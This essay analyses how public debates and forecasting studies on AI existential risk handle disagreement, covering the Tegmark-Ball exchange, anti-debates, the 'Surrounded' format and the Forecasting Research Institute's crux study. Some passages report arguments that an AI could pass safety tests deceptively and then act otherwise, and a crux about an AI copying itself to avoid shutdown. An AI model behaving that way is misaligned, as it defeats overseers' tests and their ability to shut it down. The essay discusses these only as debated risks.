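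Some guesses about an opponent's views hold up. A month after the debate, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would reach human level (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). LeCun, his opponent in the debate, has since put human-level AI 5 to 10 years away, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*.

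### What happened to the argument about timing

Byrnes's first two claims to Mitchell were about timing, the subject on which the evidence has changed most since 2023. Anthropic's models sped up a small training task by 2.9 times in May 2025 and by about 52 times a year later. Tegmark said in 2026 that most of the serious technical people he knows no longer talk about decades. Even Erdil, the sceptic in the November 2026 conversation with Kokotajlo, didn't rule out an explosion in AI ability within three years. In 2023 Mitchell could treat superhuman AI as too remote to discuss. That view is now very hard to defend, and Byrnes was right that nobody should have been nearly certain of it.

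Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, though, and Bengio's range doesn't begin until 2028. Faster progress has made A in his poll more likely. That weakens Mitchell's reason for voting no, which relied on A being false, but not LeCun's main reason, which was trust in the defences.

The first sceptic to comment under von Wendt's post admired LeCun for predicting that large language models would soon be obsolete, and added, "We'll see about that." More than three years later, the strongest AI systems are still built on language models. That is awkward for LeCun, and for Byrnes, who had also thought language models were a dead end. LeCun still expects human-level AI to come from other designs with built-in guardrails, and he may be right. But he had called language models intrinsically unsafe at that level, so if they reach it first, his safe design will not be the one in use, and his case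 will depend on people deciding not to build the unsafe one.

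## Formats that combine a clock with room to probe

Byrnes and a sceptical commenter stated a real crux within a few written comments, because each could finish a thought and the other then had to answer it. Organisers of live events have tried to get some of the same effect on stage. In *Better debates* (2023), the blogger tsvibt proposed letting debaters go back and forth without prescribed turns, with helpers to define terms on a big screen, track stated cruxes and remind everyone of unfinished threads. Later organisers mostly did without the screens, and each tried to fix a different fault.

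### Questions that nobody repeats

In Toronto, Tegmark asked LeCun for a plan several times, and nobody examined the plan LeCun had. On Shapira's show in November 2025, Tegmark debated only Dean Ball, for well over an hour and without a speaking clock, so he could keep asking.

The fixed question was whether to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Ball objected in his opening that lawmakers would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition would also cover systems people want. He expected that by about 2030 an AI would have largely solved mathematics and sped up much of science without posing the dangers Tegmark feared. Shapira began the discussion by putting this objection to Tegmark, who replied that the law needn't define superintelligence and could instead require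 companies to show independent experts that a product's harms were acceptably small, as drug companies must. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing regime, not a ban, and less than four minutes after the opening statements the two were debating a different question from the one in the title.

The change helped because it gave them something specific to argue about. At 18 minutes, Tegmark asked whether it was reasonable to have no safety standards for AI. Ball talked about restaurants and the computers inside them. Tegmark asked again, this time supposing a company across the street from a sandwich shop had built a superintelligence and could legally release it. Ball said the company would be liable for any harm. "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Tegmark asked. Ball granted that lawsuits don't help in that case, and that they work badly for most very unlikely disasters, because the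 damages would be more than any company could pay. The exchange took about four minutes. At 28 minutes, Ball said standards for general AI models would come gradually, over a decade or more. Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence, and Ball said, "Maybe. Yes."

These were modest concessions, but Tegmark got both with short follow-up questions, which four people sharing 40 minutes in Toronto had seldom managed.

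Ball named a crux himself at about 58 minutes. Tegmark wanted companies to need approval before building a superintelligence, while Ball wanted the law to respond mostly to harms as they appeared. Tegmark accepted this description at once, so it passes the first two tests, but it nearly restates the conclusion they were debating. Ball's reason for opposing prior approval was more useful. He thought it would lock in whatever regulators believed when they designed the system, and could even leave people less safe. He said the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tests drugs on large populations because its founders assumed that a disease is the same in everyone, an approach that works badly for treatments tailored to one patient. Tegmark asked if he would close the FDA. Ball said he would reform it, and Tegmark took this as agreement.

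### The host proposes a crux

At 1:08:24, Shapira suggested that Ball and Tegmark might agree about policy more than it sounded, and that the crux might be what each expected to happen if governments did little more than they already had. He asked Ball for his P(doom), and a few minutes later asked Tegmark for his.

Ball said it was under 1%, "0.01% or something like that". Tegmark said the chance of losing control was definitely over 90% if companies could go on releasing whatever they liked. He cited a calculation he had made with three MIT students about recursive scalable oversight, a popular proposal to use AI systems to help people supervise stronger ones. In their most optimistic scenario, the oversight failed 92% of the time.

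The two figures are hard to compare because they estimate different outcomes. Ball estimated the chance that AI systems would take over the world and kill large numbers of people, while Tegmark estimated the chance that people would lose control. Tegmark had asked whether a permanent dictatorship like the one in *1984* would count as doom, and nobody had answered. Shapira then summed up the difference as "0.1% versus 90%". The 0.1% was ten times the figure Ball had given, and Shapira repeated it in his recap.

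Tegmark missed a chance to challenge Ball here. An hour earlier he had said that a company must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 a year before it can start building a nuclear reactor. Ball's 0.01% is also one in 10,000, though he gave no period for it. Tegmark could have asked why an AI company should be free to take that chance with everyone's lives when a power company has to prove that a single reactor is safe enough.

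P(doom) does not clearly pass the first of the three tests. Neither debater named it as the belief his conclusion rested on, although Ball came close in his opening when he said he simply put a lower probability on Tegmark's risks. It passes the second, because both plainly accepted that they disagreed about it. The third is harder to judge. Shapira told viewers afterwards that the policy views were "totally downstream" of P(doom), and that the two men would propose very similar policies if they met halfway, at 25% or 40%.

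That is probably about half right for Ball. He had already conceded that very unlikely disasters call for something beyond lawsuits, so a much higher estimate would give him a reason to want more. But when Shapira asked for his own nightmare scenario, Ball described a state in which a small group controls a tool of violence and most people have very little power. He thought this was very likely and that many kinds of regulation, including licensing, would make it more likely. If his estimate were 25%, he would have to weigh the two dangers against each other. The claim looks even weaker for Tegmark. He argued in his closing statement that nobody could earn a living after superintelligence and that people would be throwing away control of their own future. Both objections would still apply if he came to think extinction unlikely.

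Still, the number clarified where Ball and Tegmark disagreed. Ball had told Robert Wiblin in an interview that autumn that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. So he and Tegmark largely agreed that superintelligence was coming, a question that had taken up much of the Toronto debate, but disagreed about whether it would be dangerous.

### An agreement that slipped past

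Asking for the number also had a drawback. After giving his estimate, Ball had imagined a law under which the Supreme Court would vote in public on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support the law, but he wouldn't worry much about the outcome, because he expected all nine justices to vote no. He feared instead a board of union representatives and other interested parties, who would block a useful model because it might eliminate jobs. He asked Tegmark whether that danger was real.

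Tegmark said he totally agreed. He said he would be very happy to start with one light requirement, that before launching a system, companies make a good quantitative case that it won't overthrow the US government. Minutes earlier, Ball had said he was open, depending on the details, to guarantees from AI companies about tests of their models. Their positions were now very close, and the remaining question was whether a narrow rule would stay narrow.

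Shapira then said "Before Dean responds" and asked Tegmark for his P(doom). When Ball next spoke at any length, he argued that no AI company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. He never said whether he would accept Tegmark's minimum. One of tsvibt's helpers, keeping a list of open threads, would have noticed the omission.

The later discussion produced one good exchange about the danger itself. Ball observed that every general-purpose technology improves itself in a sense, since people use iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and none of these loops had ever run out of control. Tegmark replied that people had always been part of the loop and had set its pace. He contrasted this with a nuclear explosion, where people aren't part of the loop and the doubling happens very fast. Ball didn't get to answer, because Tegmark moved on to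 China and Shapira then asked Ball for his nightmare scenarios.

The fixed question was most useful at the end. In his closing, Ball correctly pointed out that Tegmark hadn't spent much time defending the statement on banning superintelligence. Ball could make that criticism only because Tegmark had a set statement to defend.

### Arguing to win

Sabien warned that people who argue to win have a reason to hide the belief their position depends on. The anti-debate asks them to reveal it voluntarily. The invitation to Synthesis Media's live *Anti-Debate on AI* in Berkeley promised a debate in which nobody tries to defeat anyone and both participants come away with a more complex view. Ball and Kokotajlo began with an ordinary debate, then Boeree moved them on to steelmanning, self-criticism and synthesis. About 85 people attended, and TuneIn lists the recording as an episode of just under 86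 minutes, dated 1 April 2026.

In the most interesting stage, debaters attack their own arguments. An honest debater has to say which part is weakest, which an opponent in Toronto might have needed the whole evening to find out. But debaters can easily fake this by criticising a supporting point instead of the crux they want to protect, and still look humble.

Boeree's prompt worked against the format. Synthesis Media had promised to get past simple yes/no choices such as speeding up or slowing down, but the prompt was another two-sided choice, with government regulation on one side and the market and tech CEOs on the other. It also left out how dangerous AI is, so the two participants could compromise on regulation without learning why one of them was more frightened.

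It is hard to credit the format with any agreement between Kokotajlo and Ball. *Anti-Debate* (Boeree, 2026), posted to the Effective Altruism Forum two weeks after the episode, described the stages but named no conclusion that the two had reached together. They had also shared ground beforehand. In 2024 they discussed rules that would make AI labs more open and protect whistleblowers on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. If they agreed about transparency in 2026, that agreement may have predated the episode.

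Boeree called the format experimental and asked readers whom they had found more compelling and how she could improve it. The post got ten points and no comments, so on that evidence the format is still experimental.

Other people have used the name for different formats. Limberg and Barnes (2019), in *What Our Politics Needs Now*, criticised the canned answers in US presidential debates and wanted a contest based on the ability to respond to evidence. The organisers of Systems Souls Society's "antidebate" object to the value that debates put on speed and to playing to the crowd. In a post carried by Bubbles in June 2026, a blogger invited to another anti-debate agreed that standard debates have problems but was sceptical about steelmanning.

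### Hearing only one opponent

Wolfram's questions largely decided what Yudkowsky talked about for four hours, so a listener's own objection might never come up. The "Surrounded" format replaces the single opponent with many who take turns. Young counts the original series, by the online channel Jubilee, among the good debates because it covers many different arguments in a short time.

At LessOnline in June 2026, Shapira defended three claims for 15 minutes each: that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that people won't align the first such systems, and that the outcome will be lethal even if they do. The audience used flags to decide how long each challenger stayed.

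The first five challengers lasted a little over three minutes each on average. The first, Igor, argued that training such a system might need more electricity than the world has. Shapira replied that a human brain runs on 20 watts, so much more efficient machines must be possible. Igor said he didn't expect them before 2032, but Shapira counted that as soon, which ended the disagreement. Only the third challenger asked what "godlike" and "soon" meant. Shapira defined both broadly. Even 2050 was "pretty soon", and "godlike" meant roughly how today's civilisation would look to someone from the year zero. The challenger ended up mostly agreeing. As with "poses" in Toronto, the speakers could have settled the wording in advance and used the time for something else.

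The short turns hurt the fourth exchange more, and it was the best of the five. Shapira had argued that an AI could pass every safety test the way a cheating student passes an exam, and then do something else once it was free. His challenger, Ishan, summarised this and then objected that it assumed AIs start out wanting to kill people and that training only covers this up. He said a new model starts out blank, and when today's models misbehave, it is because developers have accidentally trained them to. Shapira replied that five billion years ago nobody could have pointed to an example of life, yet life was a state that planets would eventually reach, and that superintelligent replicators are another such state. Ishan said that a claim that grand would have needed evidence then, and still needs it now. Shapira began to explain why it was wrong to demand this of a prediction about something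 unprecedented, but the flags went up as he was saying "Imagine some—".

After five minutes of talking, they had just reached the question of whether theory can justify fear of something nobody has seen. That is close to the deepest disagreement the Forecasting Research Institute found in an eight-week study.

In *Debate experiments*, Young complains that the circle in Jubilee's series removes good debaters over one specific argument. That may be what happened to Ishan, but a flag doesn't show why someone raised it. Shapira told the LessOnline challengers not to take the flags personally, since some were probably objections to where he was taking the conversation. If so, the audience was removing challengers partly because of what Shapira had said.

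The format also tends to give the defender the last word. In four of the first five exchanges, the flags went up while Shapira was speaking, just after he had finished, or as the challenger started to reply. Slava, the fifth challenger, argued that future AIs will be teams of agents whose messages people can read, much like a company's departments. Shapira agreed that this would make them easier to inspect. He then spent more than a minute arguing that a self-copying program would avoid being so easy to read, and Slava never got to answer.

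The sixth challenger, Peter Clark, said that a truly intelligent machine would come to value life, whatever its makers had programmed it to do. Shapira recognised this as a denial of the orthogonality thesis and explained the thesis within a minute. Nobody in Toronto had explained it to Mitchell in an hour and a half. Shapira had the advantage of having chosen the claims and heard the argument many times.

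### Too little time

People most often explain a failed debate by saying that the speakers needed more time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran something like a test of this explanation.

It had already run a large tournament in 2022, in which specialists in various risks and superforecasters (generalists with outstanding forecasting records) estimated threats to humanity and argued about them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that participants discussed their forecasts for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, and that neither side changed the other's views much. Critics, including Scott Alexander, suspected that the participants hadn't spent enough time on AI in particular, or hadn't understood the case for worrying about it.

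The institute ran a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It recruited 22 people. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. They worked for eight weeks, mostly in writing on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls and stepped in on the forum when the tone became combative.

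The median sceptic spent 80 hours, nearly nineteen times the length of Yudkowsky's conversation with Wolfram. The forecasts are for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median hours | Median forecast before | Median forecast after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
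| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five points, or a fifth, nearly all because the concerned group's median fell. That change overstates the effect of the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover that people survive, and the last gave no reason.

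Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result, because members of both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well during the project and afterwards. They had steelmanned one another every fortnight for two months, so the result counts against the anti-debate as a way to reach agreement.

On the other side, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Familiarity may well persuade people, but people who are already worried also read more about safety. At Harvard, the people who had known little changed their views most, so perhaps much of the effect comes from the first hour of exposure. The institute's sceptics had already kept their forecasts below 1% in the 2022 tournament, so the study started with people whom one long discussion had failed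 to persuade. Undecided people might have moved further.

### How much the best cruxes explained

Rosenberg and colleagues used "crux" more narrowly than Sabien, to mean a question that somebody can check, usually by 2030, and whose answer would change people's forecasts of catastrophe the most on average. The participants and researchers proposed about 250 ideas, tested 33 of them in ten-minute forecasts, and spent about an hour each on the four most promising.

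"On average" is a demanding standard. Take a concerned forecaster who puts the risk at 25% and a question with a 20% chance of a yes. Suppose a yes would cut the forecast to 6.2%. A no must then raise it to 29.7%, because the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, have to average out at the present forecast:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

Four times out of five, this apparently dramatic question would move the forecaster by less than five points. Rosenberg and colleagues use this example to show how informative the better cruxes are. They estimate that such a question would give a forecaster 5–10% as much information as an oracle who knew whether the catastrophe would happen.

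One of the strongest questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if the answer were yes, and the concerned would become less worried if it were no. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer is expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

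Many of debaters' favourite subjects were weaker cruxes, including near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which take up a good part of most public debates. The two groups also needed different news to change their minds. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. The sceptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive, and Shapira and Ishan had reached this point when the flags went up.

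One highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that when people you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something. The finding also suggests that a debater on stage will have a hard time persuading sceptics, because they are most likely to be persuaded by other sceptics.

The two sides were much closer on the long run. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put a 30% chance on AI causing extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being, and the concerned group put 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045,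 and the sceptics' was 2450. The Munk motion had no date, and both groups would have given it a good deal of support if they had read it as covering a thousand years.

With so few people, the medians could easily have come out a few points different. But the two groups failed to converge after eight weeks of moderated, mostly written work, so it is hard to believe that Bengio and LeCun would have agreed if Griffiths had given them another hour. The eight weeks did produce a fairly precise account of why the groups disagreed.

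The study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025, and *CruxBench* (2026) cites it under its new title. The subtitle changed from the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration in the 2024 report to only its "limits" in the journal version.

Some of the forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked against events. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both specialists and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Specialists had given a 21.4% chance to the score that AI systems went on to achieve on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, and superforecasters had given it 9.3%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

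Nine of the eleven sceptics in the follow-up study were superforecasters from that tournament, and AI had just advanced much faster than most superforecasters expected. This needn't change the sceptics' view of extinction, because progress in AI abilities was a weak crux for them. But they had also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which the rapid progress called into question.
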